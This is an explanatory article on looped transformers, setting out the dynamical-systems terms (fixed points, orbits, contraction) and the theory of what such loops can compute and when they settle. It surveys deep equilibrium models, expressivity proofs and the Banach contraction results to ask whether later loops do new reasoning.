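# Whether looped transformers explore or only converge to fixed points

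## What it means to loop a transformer, and what is in dispute

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities for the next token. In the usual design, every layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and every token goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is.

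A looped transformer, also called a "recurrent-depth" transformer, applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights. Each pass through the block is a loop, and the latent state is the set of vectors, one per token, that each loop updates. Looping adds depth and computation but no weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives Nanbeige 4.2 as a simple example. It runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 effective layers with the weights of 22, at almost double the computation. Its developers stopped at two passes because more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. Other looped models run their block dozens of times.

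Write z(t) for the latent state after t loops and x for the input. One loop is then

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x)

where f is the repeated block, the same f every time. Most designs keep a few ordinary layers outside it: a prelude, which turns the tokens into x, and a coda, which turns the last latent state into next-token probabilities. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, Huginn, with two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers. With 32 loops, those eight layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Huginn's latent state starts out as random noise, so everything the model has to work on must come in through x.

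Feeding x into every loop, as the equation does, is called input injection or recall. Geiping and colleagues justify it by analogy with gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a function by taking many small downhill steps. Each step has to use the data again, or the end point depends only on the starting point. Ouro, a family of looped language models, does not use input injection. Its prompt enters once, and after that only the latent state carries it, a design that *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls a "carry loop".

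### Loops and written reasoning

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. The mainstream way to use more of it is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens that feed back in as input before it gives its answer. A looped model can use more before it writes anything by running additional loops, which increase its serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computing steps between one written token and the next.

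One argument for loops is that a latent state can carry more information between steps than a written token can. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each written token carries at most 16 bits, whereas the latent state holds 5,280 numbers per token, though a trained model may not use all of that capacity. Loops also save memory because they don't lengthen the context, and Geiping and colleagues stress that their model trains on ordinary text, without needing worked demonstrations.

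A chain of thought keeps its earlier steps as text that both later steps and human readers can read, while a loop overwrites its state. An intermediate result that a later loop needs has to be preserved in the same vectors, where nobody can read it without special tools. A model can use both methods, and looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning, as Raschka pointed out when reports described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped model.

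### Where a loop can end up

A function applied repeatedly to its own output is a dynamical system, and the terms used in the dispute come from the study of such systems. If the latent state were a single number rather than thousands of vectors, four simple loops would show most of what can happen.

| Loop | Slope of f | Successive states | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = 0.5z + 3 | 0.5 | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63 … | settles at 6 |
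| f(z) = 2z − 6 | 2 | 6.1, 6.2, 6.4, 6.8, 7.6 … | runs away from 6 |
| f(z) = 12 − z | −1 | 4, 8, 4, 8 … | circles around 6 |
| f(z) = z + 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 … | moves on for ever |

A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged. The number 6 is a fixed point of the first three loops, but only the loop with slope 0.5 pulls nearby states towards it. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the region of starting states that end there. For 0.5z + 3, the attractor is the single point 6 and the basin is every number. The loop 12 − z produces an orbit, in which the state circles through a bounded set without settling. The loop z + 0.5 produces a drift, in which the state keeps moving and never settles. The step change is the distance between the states of two successive loops. It shrinks towards zero when the state settles (3, 1.5, 0.75)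 and stays constant in the orbit (4) and the drift (0.5).

When the state has many numbers, the single slope is replaced by a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian, which records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For one token of Huginn, it would have 5,280 × 5,280 entries, or nearly 28 million. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small changes in the state along particular directions, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value among them. If the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, nearby states converge to that point. If it is above 1, nearby states move away along at least one direction, and in practice the state will hardly ever settle there.

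Contraction is a stricter condition than convergence. It requires a map to bring *any* two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point for a given input x and converges to it from any starting state. Reaching the same final state from different starting states is called path independence. Labovich (2026) points out in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that a contraction that receives its input only as a starting state is useless, because it gives every input the same output. For example, the loop 0.5z + 3 converges to 6 whether it starts from 0 or from 100. Input injection fixes this by supplying x at every step. The loop 0.5z + x converges to 2x, so its fixed point depends on the input.

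### From Universal Transformers to deep equilibrium models

Networks that settle on an answer are older than transformers. In lecture slides, Zico Kolter traces them to work on recurrent backpropagation in 1987 and 1990. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced looping to the transformer in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Older recurrent networks process a sequence word by word, whereas the Universal Transformer loops through depth, repeatedly applying one shared block that updates the vectors at all positions at once. Under certain assumptions the design is Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle carry out any computation.

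Dehghani and colleagues also used a learned halting score to stop each position separately. On bAbI, a set of question-answering tasks over short stories, positions took 2.3 steps on average when the question needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. This was early evidence that a looped model uses more loops on harder questions, though the spread within each group (0.8, 1.1 and 2.2 steps) is large compared with the differences between them. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a trend of dropping learned halting from later versions. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) found that the number of steps a model with learned halting took barely grew with the depth that unfamiliar problems needed. When the task was to determine whether a path connects two points in a network, that model's accuracy fell to chance once the path had eight or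 more links.

The next step went in the opposite direction, towards removing the loops altogether. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that when a network repeats one layer, each repetition tends to contribute less than the one before, until the state reaches an equilibrium. If the equilibrium is where the loops lead anyway, they argued, a model may as well compute it directly. A deep equilibrium model therefore defines its output as the state z⋆ that satisfies

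z⋆ = f(z⋆, x)

and finds it with a root-finding method, an algorithm that searches for the z at which f(z, x) − z equals zero. The result matches a network of infinitely many identical layers, provided that the layers converge.

Training is where the idea pays off. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, normally goes back through the loops one at a time and needs the stored state of each, so its memory use grows with the number of loops. At a fixed point there is a shortcut. Call the weights θ and differentiate both sides of the equation. The weights affect the right-hand side directly and also through z⋆, which gives

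dz⋆/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J · dz⋆/dθ

with J the Jacobian of f at z⋆. Collecting the terms in dz⋆/dθ and multiplying by the effect of z⋆ on the training loss ℓ yields the gradient:

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z⋆) · (I − J)⁻¹ · (∂f/∂θ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is implicit differentiation. No earlier state appears anywhere in the formula, so training has to keep only z⋆, x and f, and memory stays constant however many steps the root-finder took. A one-number check: the loop 0.5z + θ settles at 2θ, so the true derivative is 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

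Bai and colleagues tested this on language modelling with WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million words. A 70-layer network with shared weights took 24.7 GB of memory to train. The equilibrium version, with the same number of parameters, took 3.3 GB and predicted the text about equally well (perplexity 29.0 against 29.2, where lower is better). But an equilibrium transformer took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run. Two years later, in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021), the same three researchers conceded that the models were slow and brittle, and added a training penalty on the Jacobian to stabilize them.

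Later work often simplifies the formula further. When the spectral radius of J is below 1, (I − J)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + J³ + …, in which each new term traces the influence of the weights back through one more loop. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the first term, I. In the one-number example, this gives a derivative of 1 instead of 2, which has the right sign but half the size. This approximation takes little computation, but its justification assumes that the model has reached a fixed point.

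The equilibrium model is one extreme, since its output depends only on the fixed point z⋆, not on how the solver reaches it. If ordinary looped transformers behave the same way, their loops are just a slow root-finder. That would still leave open whether the root-finding involves any reasoning.

### What "explore" can mean

People who say that a looped transformer explores, or deny it, tend to have one of the following in mind.

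1. Late work: the later loops still do computing that the answer depends on.
2. Search: the latent state visits rival candidate answers before it ends on one.
3. Reach: with more loops the model gets to answers that it cannot get to with fewer.

Reach implies late work, at least on the problems where the additional loops made the difference, but late work does not imply reach, since late loops might only raise the probability of an answer that was already the most probable. Search implies neither, because the state can pass through several wrong answers and end on another. Geiping and colleagues had something like search in mind when they hoped that many loops in a high-dimensional space would allow exploration of "multiple directions simultaneously". Most of the accuracy results that people cite in favour of looping concern reach.

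None of the three is the opposite of converging, and a method of computing square roots that is centuries old makes this easy to see. To find the square root of x, take a guess z and replace it with the average of z and x/z:

z(t+1) = (z(t) + x/z(t)) / 2

This is Newton's method applied to z² = x, and it is already a loop with input injection. If z is too large, x/z is too small, so their average is closer to the root. For x = 2 and a starting guess of 1, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The state has one correct digit after the first loop, three after the second, six after the third and twelve after the fourth. Every loop adds information that was not in the state before, and the sequence still converges. The slope of f at the root is 0, so this fixed point attracts as strongly as a fixed point can.

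Later loops of Newton's method therefore still improve the answer. More loops also let it solve inputs that a few loops cannot. Three loops give the root of 2 to four decimal places, but the root of 2,000,000 takes fourteen from the same starting guess, and stopping after three gives about 250,000 instead of about 1,414. The method doesn't search, because it never compares one candidate root with another.

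The same loop has a second fixed point, −1.4142, which it reaches from a starting guess of −1. The positive numbers are the basin of one root and the negative numbers are the basin of the other, so the starting guess determines which root the loop reaches, and it may be the wrong one. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports a similar problem in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network that loops two modules at different speeds. On hard Sudoku puzzles, its state sometimes converged to a fixed point that was not the solution. In other cases, the error stayed flat for many steps and then dropped to zero almost at once. Ren and Liu describe the overall pattern as guessing, but under the definitions above it is a form of search, though not a very good one.

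Orbits can also be useful. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) examines a looped transformer whose latent state cycles while it computes parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The task calls for a state that flips between "odd" and "even", so the state need not settle until the string ends.

### The disagreement, and what could settle it

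Researchers who build these models disagree about whether settling to a fixed point is good. Wang and colleagues treat it as the main defect of recurrent networks, because as the state nears a fixed point its updates shrink and later steps stop having any effect, which limits the network's effective depth. Their model repeatedly resets its faster module so that the module has something new to converge to. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, instead treat a stable fixed point as a sign that the reasoning is complete. They worry about overthinking, the loss of accuracy when a model runs for more loops than it needs. Labovich also favors convergence, arguing that a model can run for an arbitrary number of loops and still give a trustworthy result only if it reaches a correct fixed point.

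The two positions are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues object to a state that converges too early, while Yang and colleagues object to one that never converges or converges to the wrong point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four models and found that Huginn and two others settled quickly while Ouro kept drifting, which gives both sides some support. The remaining empirical question is whether the state stops changing before or after the useful computation is finished.

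Several findings would support the view that additional loops do new reasoning. Harder problems should need more loops, as Newton's method needs more steps for 2,000,000 than for 2. Disturbing or skipping a late loop should change answers. Intermediate results should appear in the latent state in the order a solution needs them. Proofs that loops can run a given algorithm are weaker evidence, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Accuracy that rises with the number of loops can also mislead. A model trained with 32 loops may do badly when stopped after 8 only because its coda never learned to read such an early state, so the fair comparison is with a model trained with 8 loops.

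The view that looped transformers only converge to fixed points would gain support if the answer settled after a few loops, on hard problems as well as easy ones, and later loops only made the change per step smaller. It would gain more support if the loops could be removed. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) report such a case in *Solve the Loop*. They trained language models to refine a first guess until it reached a fixed point. During training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that they could later remove the refinement with little loss. The loop had helped in training but did almost nothing when the model answered. Reaching the same fixed point with a root-finder would be weaker evidence, since the root-finder also has to compute.

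Evidence for search in particular would be complete rival answers in the decoded states, or different final answers from different starting states. Path independence would count against the second.

How far the state moves in each loop is a poor guide to how much the loop computes. The drift z + 0.5 moves the state by the same amount at every loop forever, but it only counts the loops. Newton's loop moves the state by only about two millionths in the step that takes it from six correct digits to twelve.

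## Proofs of what looped transformers can compute

Newton's method computes a square root as it converges. Theorists have worked out much of the mathematics of whether a looped transformer could do something comparable. Nearly all their results are existence proofs, which show that for a given task, some setting of the weights makes the loop solve it within a stated number of passes. Such a proof can refute the claim that looping is useless in principle.

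### Running a program, one instruction per loop

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that it runs programs. Separate parts of the input hold the program's instructions, its memory and a scratchpad. In each loop, the model reads the current instruction, copies the numbers it needs from memory to the scratchpad, does the arithmetic, writes the result back to memory and moves to the next instruction.

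The simplest version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(A, B, C). It subtracts the number at address A from the one at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C; otherwise it continues with the next line. This one instruction is enough to write any program. The model needs nine layers and two attention heads to run SUBLEQ, and thirteen layers for versions that invert matrices or train a small neural network. A longer program takes more loops but no more layers.

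A program can end with a line that subtracts a memory cell from itself and jumps back to the same line. The result is always zero, so the jump always happens, and later loops don't change the state. The state has reached a fixed point because the program has finished.

Giannou and colleagues warn that their construction "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Its power comes from repeating a block that can read and write memory, and that block does not need attention. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) gives a similar proof for a looped stack of 23 plain feed-forward layers.

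### Pointer doubling

At one instruction per loop, a transformer is a slow computer. Attention allows something faster, because every token can look up another token at the same time. Suppose each token i stores a pointer p(i) to some other token, and the task is to find where a chain of pointers leads. Following one link per loop takes sixteen loops for sixteen links. In pointer doubling, every token instead replaces its pointer with the pointer of the token it points to:

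p(i) becomes p(p(i))

With one attention head, token i can attend to the token at position p(i) and copy that token's pointer. Each loop doubles the number of links that a pointer spans.

The same rule can be applied to a chain and to a ring. In the chain, tokens are numbered 0 to 16, and each points to the one before it, except token 0, the root, which points to itself. In the ring of five tokens, 0 points to 1, 1 to 2, and so on until 4 points back to 0.

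| Loops done | Links each pointer has followed | Chain: token 16 points to | Ring of five: token 0 points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 2 |

On the chain, four loops cross all sixteen links. Every token then points to the root, and later loops change nothing. On the ring, the pointers reach 2, 4, 3 and 1 places ahead and then repeat, an orbit with period four. The rule is the same in both cases, so whether this loop converges or orbits depends on its input. Converging also doesn't guarantee a useful result. On a ring of sixteen, every token points to itself after four loops, which is a fixed point that retains no information about the ring's order.

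A close relative of this task is p-hop induction, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a string's last letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this p times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single layer can solve it in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 16 hops take six loops and 32 hops take seven. The layer needs at most three attention heads and roughly log n bits of numerical precision for a string of length n. The number of loops grows at the same rate as a lower bound on the depth of transformers without loops, from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), so looping adds little or no depth here.

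Saunshi and colleagues also trained models on the task. One layer looped six times was 99.9% accurate at 16 hops and 99.5% accurate at 32. The same layer used once was 49% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Six loops is one fewer than their construction needs for 32 hops, so the trained model cannot have been using exactly that construction.

Doubling also speeds up the composition of a long list of operations. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, so doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing one of the 120. To compose n of them, a model can combine neighbors in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer with two attention heads can do this for any finite group in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops. Their construction needs a feed-forward network large enough to hold the group's whole multiplication table, which takes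 14,442 hidden units for the 120 rearrangements. The vectors also have to widen slightly as the list gets longer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a looped transformer that decides whether a path leads from one given node to another in a graph, a network of nodes and links. After ℓ loops, the model has marked every pair of nodes joined by a path of at most 2^ℓ links. In the next loop, it marks the pair (i, j) if, for some node k, the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) are already marked. A graph with n nodes takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops of a two-layer block, with 17 layers before the loop and one after it. For 128 nodes, that makes 7 loops and 32 layers, a normal depth for a language model. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, blank tokens that the model uses as storage, which is more than two million for 128 nodes.

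On the ring of five, this method reaches a fixed point after two loops, because paths of at most four links join every pair. It keeps earlier results, whereas pointer doubling overwrites each pointer with a longer one. Convergence therefore depends on both the update rule and the input.

### Depth, width and padding

These logarithmic counts matter because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a yes-or-no problem on inputs of every length only if the problem is in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that graph connectivity and some regular languages lie outside TC⁰. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine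 with a fixed number of internal states can recognize as it reads.

With loops, one fixed set of weights can handle both problems at any input length. For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction loops a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and adds nine more layers at the end. They also proved that more width is a poor substitute for loops, since a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC⁰ even if its vectors or its padding grow polynomially with the input. The same is true of a transformer that writes on the order of log n steps of chain of thought.

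In a companion paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many padding tokens, which let it do more work in parallel, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Looping adds steps that can depend on earlier ones. If the transformer also loops on the order of (log n)^d times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the corresponding class for circuits of depth (log n)^d.

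Some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, seem inherently sequential. Looped transformers cannot solve them with a number of loops that grows like a power of log n unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, and most theorists think they are not.

The proofs idealize the transformer in three ways. Attention goes entirely to the best-matching tokens instead of spreading over all of them, each layer can read selected parts of the state, and numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n, so precision grows with the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the width of the model hardly matter but that precision does. With a fixed number of bits, a padded transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates and does not include even parity. Loops still add expressive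 power at fixed precision.

### Loops against chain of thought

Saunshi and colleagues showed that a single layer looped L times can reproduce any transformer with L layers. If R of those layers are distinct, the single layer needs R times as many attention heads and roughly R times the hidden width, because it in effect contains every distinct layer and switches on the right one in each loop. Looping therefore saves parameters only when the original transformer repeats layers, which ordinary transformers don't do.

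They proved a similar result for chain of thought. If a transformer writes m intermediate tokens and always picks the most likely one, a looped transformer of similar size can produce the same output in m loops. The looped model starts with m dummy tokens after the input. Loop t leaves the earlier positions unchanged and fills in the t-th dummy token, much as the original model would have written its t-th token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Looped Transformers* that the construction also uses wider vectors and more attention heads, so the guarantee does not come from the loops alone. The proof shows that m loops can replace m written tokens, but not that fewer loops would be enough.

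*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) examines when a looped transformer needs fewer steps than chain of thought. It represents a reasoning problem as a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and the arrows show which earlier results it needs. Chain of thought can work through the graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, the number of nodes. A looped transformer needs a number of loops proportional only to the graph's depth, the longest path from input to output, because it can compute all the results at one level together. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten levels. If every result depends on the one before, size and depth are the same and loops have no advantage.

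A transformer with (log n)^k loops can solve every problem in TC^k, whereas one with (log n)^k written steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), which theorists believe is smaller. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, and in the graph construction the model's weights grow with the size of the graph. So the looped model avoids the 1,023 steps partly by being big enough to hold all the additions at once.

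Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps also leaves out how much computation each one takes. A loop recomputes the vectors of the whole sequence, while a written step reuses stored results and processes one new token. Xu and Sato reply that the waiting time is similar because loops make better use of parallel hardware. That is a fair defense of the comparison for speed, but not for total arithmetic.

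Chain of thought can do better than looping on problems that call for randomness. A model that samples its tokens can run a randomized algorithm, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by drawing candidates at random. Xu and Sato proved that chain of thought can approximate some counts that a deterministic loop cannot feasibly compute, and can sample from some probability distributions that the loop cannot. Their looped model starts from the token vectors, so the theorem does not cover a model like Huginn, which starts from random noise.

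### Complicated answers from simple fixed points

None of these theorems requires the state to settle. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies loops that must settle, such as those in deep equilibrium models, and asks how complicated the fixed point can be when each pass through the loop is simple. The answer bears on the dispute because people often suspect that a loop that converges cannot be doing much.

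Their main example is the function 1/x for x between 0 and 1. The function shoots up as x nears zero, so an ordinary network needs more layers or more width to follow it closer to zero. A loop can avoid the steep part by solving the equation xy = 1 for y:

y(t+1) = y(t) − η(x · y(t) − 1)

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. The update involves no division, and no term in it blows up. Subtracting the true answer from both sides shows that each loop multiplies the error by 1 − ηx, so the update is a contraction for every positive x and converges to 1/x. With η = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the loop needs the following numbers of passes to come within 1% of the answer.

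| x | 1/x | Loops needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 919 |

After t loops the state can be at most ηt. With η = 0.5, the state cannot exceed 50 after 100 loops, whatever the input, and reaching the answer 100 takes at least 200 loops. More loops therefore make new answers reachable, even though the loop only approaches its fixed point.

The general theorem concerns blocks that Liu and colleagues call regular. A regular block's output changes at a limited rate as the input x changes, though the limit may rise in proportion to the size of the state. For each input, the block is also a contraction in the state. The theorem is that the fixed points of regular blocks can express every locally Lipschitz function, and no others. A function is locally Lipschitz if its steepness is limited near each input, even if no single limit holds for all inputs. For example,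 1/x is locally Lipschitz if zero is excluded from the inputs.

The theorem requires a regular block, which must be simple in x, so the steepness of the fixed point comes from iterating. Near x = 0.01, the update changes by at most about 50 units per unit of x, while its fixed point changes by 10,000. Without the regularity requirement, the claim would be trivial, because a block could compute the right answer itself and move the state a fixed fraction of the way towards it at each step.

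In the example, the answer can grow so large because the pull towards the fixed point weakens as x approaches zero. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training methods that cap the steepness of the fixed point everywhere, since the cap makes a model more robust but gives up the advantage of iterating. Their theorem assumes contraction, but a trained language model may not be contractive.

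### Why every finite loop ends up repeating

If the input stays fixed, the block is deterministic, and the latent state is stored with finite precision, as it is on a computer, a looped transformer must eventually reach a fixed point or enter a repeating cycle of states, called an orbit. The proof uses nothing specific to transformers. The latent state has some finite number S of possible values, so within S loops it must return to a value it has already had. From there the block repeats the same computations, and the state goes through the same sequence again and again. If that sequence contains only one state, the loop has reached a fixed point. Otherwise it is in an orbit.

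A drift cannot last forever in finite precision. A loop that adds 0.5 to z each time grows without limit in exact arithmetic, but in 16-bit half precision it climbs from 0 to 1,024 in 2,048 loops and then stays there, because the format cannot represent 1,024.5 and rounds it down to 1,024.

The argument holds only if the loop is deterministic and has finitely many possible states. If the block receives the number of the current loop, that number is part of the state. When the model writes a new token, its input changes and the count of states starts again. On real hardware, rounding can vary between runs, and then the loop is not strictly deterministic. Because finite memory allows only finitely many states, claims that looped transformers are Turing-complete depend on memory that can grow, through longer inputs, more padding or more precise numbers.

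The bound S is also far too large to be useful in practice. A single Huginn token with 5,280 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^84,480 possible states, a number with more than 25,000 digits. A loop could compute usefully for longer than anyone would run it before settling or cycling. Every model that meets the conditions eventually settles or cycles, so this fact cannot count as evidence that a particular model has stopped reasoning.

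The useful question is how many loops the model runs before it reaches a state that will recur. On the chain of sixteen links, this takes four loops. On the ring of five, it takes none, because the starting state is already part of the cycle. In the model that runs programs, this phase lasts as long as the program does.

### What the theorems leave out

Training may not find the weights that a proof describes, and on the doubling tasks it often finds something slower. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers to compose group elements, a task that pairing solves in about log₂ n loops. On two of the groups they tested, every model that learned the task worked through the list from left to right, finishing a roughly constant number of positions per loop. That number depended on how many loops the model was trained with.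 Models trained with as many loops as positions advanced one position per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many advanced four. Models trained with only about log₂ n loops still went left to right, at about two positions per loop, and ran out of loops on the longer lists.

The pattern is much the same when models follow pointers. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow links round a ring of 16 nodes. A model that doubled the distance covered with each loop could follow eight links in three loops. In two of three training runs, a model with 16 loops available advanced about one link per loop and reached the answer by the twelfth loop. A model with only four loops, each through a larger block, followed several links in one loop. In both studies, training seems to have produced a method just fast enough for the number of loops available.

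On other tasks, training may not find a suitable method. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that looping clearly helped on p-hop induction but did not help a model count beyond its training range.

The proofs also don't cover how to determine when a model should stop. They fix the number of loops in advance as a function of the input length, and somebody outside the model has to supply it. Extra loops do no harm to pointer doubling on a chain with a root, but if the task is to move exactly sixteen links round a ring, a fifth loop brings the total to 32 and gives the wrong answer. No general stopping rule can exist for a looped transformer that runs arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Narrower rules are possible. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed v of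 their trained models, in positions per loop, and stopped after n/v loops, which gave almost the best accuracy available at any number of loops.

The number of loops needed also depends heavily on the kind of problem. The next table gives the loop counts for the constructions above on problems of size 1,024, with η = 0.5 in the last row.

| Task | Loops | What else the construction uses |
|---|---|---|
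| Compose 1,024 group elements | 10 | vectors that widen with log n |
| Find a path in a graph of 1,024 nodes | 10 | about 1.1 billion padding tokens |
| Follow 1,024 hops in a string | 12 | numbers with about log n bits |
| Replay 1,024 steps of chain of thought | 1,024 | 1,024 dummy tokens, slightly wider vectors |
| Run 1,024 program instructions | 1,024 | tokens for the program and its memory |
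| Compute 1/x at x = 1/1,024 to within 1% | about 9,400 | nothing further |

The small loop counts depend on parallel work, and often on resources that grow with the problem. A user can give a trained model more loops or more padding, but its width and precision are fixed. A proof that covers inputs of every length may therefore describe a family of models rather than the single model a developer has trained. Even when one set of weights is enough in theory, a trained model can fail on longer inputs. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found that looped models extended a learned procedure somewhat past their training lengths before small errors in the state built up and broke it.

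## Proofs of when a loop settles

Because its memory is finite, every looped transformer eventually settles or cycles, but the resulting bound on how long this takes is too large to be practical. Contraction theorems give a practical bound by relating the loop's slope to the number of passes it needs to settle. They also show how the input must enter the loop for the settled state to be useful.

### The Banach theorem

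Stefan Banach proved the basic result in 1922. Suppose that for some number q below 1, one loop always shrinks the distance between two states to at most q times what it was. Then the loop has exactly one fixed point, every starting state leads to it, and after t loops

distance to the fixed point ≤ q^t × starting distance

The bound applies to any two states, including successive ones, so each step change is at most q times the one before. The steps therefore shrink at least as fast as a geometric series with a finite sum, so the state converges to a limit, and that limit is a fixed point. There cannot be a second fixed point, because the loop would leave both points where they are instead of bringing them closer.

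By the same series, if the last loop moved the state by s, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most s × q/(1 − q). This bound is s when q = 0.5 and 99s when q = 0.99. With q = 0.99, a model that stops when the step change falls to 0.001 may therefore still be 0.099 away from its fixed point. A threshold on the step change is of little use without an estimate of q.

The theorem also applies within a limited region. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad assume only that their loop contracts within some ball of states. This gives one fixed point in that ball, but others may exist outside it.

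### The local test and the settling time

Banach's condition must hold for every pair of states, and usually nobody can verify that for a transformer. The spectral radius is easier to use because it concerns a single point. Close to a fixed point, each loop roughly multiplies the error by the Jacobian J at that point. If J has spectral radius r below 1, errors eventually shrink by a factor of about r per loop, so shrinking an error a thousandfold takes about ln 1000 / (−ln r) loops.

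| Spectral radius | Loops to shrink an error a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 688 |

The formula breaks down when the slope is exactly 1. For example, tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, has slope 1 at its fixed point 0. Applying tanh repeatedly converges to 0, but starting from 1, it takes about 1.5 million loops to reach 0.001.

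The spectral radius gives only the long-run rate at which a disturbance shrinks, and the disturbance can grow for a while first. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) illustrates this with an error made of two numbers, (a, b), which each loop turns into (0.9a + 5b, 0.9b). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but an error of (0, 1) grows about fivefold in the first loop and reaches 19 times its original size by the ninth. It takes 55 loops to fall below its original size and 128 to fall to a thousandth of it, about twice the 66 in the table.

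A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in one step, here slightly above 5. When the Jacobian's operator norm exceeds 1, the loop is not a contraction in ordinary distance, even if every small disturbance eventually dies out. But whenever the spectral radius is below 1, the loop contracts near the fixed point under some other measure of distance. Labovich uses this fact to turn the local test into proofs about convergence.

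### Why the input has to enter every loop

Settling is easy to arrange and worthless by itself, as three loops on a single number show.

| Loop | Start | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + x | any | 2x |
| 0.5z | any | 0 |
| tanh(2z) | above 0 | +0.96 |
| tanh(2z) | below 0 | −0.96 |

The first two loops are contractions, so where they end does not depend on where they start. Of these two, only the one that receives x at every step gives an answer that depends on x. The third loop has two attracting fixed points, with slopes of about 0.17. It also has a fixed point at 0, but the slope there is 2, so any small push away from it grows. Starts of 0.01 and 3 both end at +0.96. If the question enters only as the starting state, the third loop's answer depends only on the question's sign.

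Labovich proves a general version for any smooth loop without input injection. A fixed point solves f(z) − z = 0, which has as many equations as unknowns. Such a system normally has isolated solutions, just as two lines in a plane normally cross at one point. For example, the loop az + b has a single fixed point unless a = 1. If a = 1 and b = 0, every number is a fixed point, but this stops being true if either weight changes even slightly.

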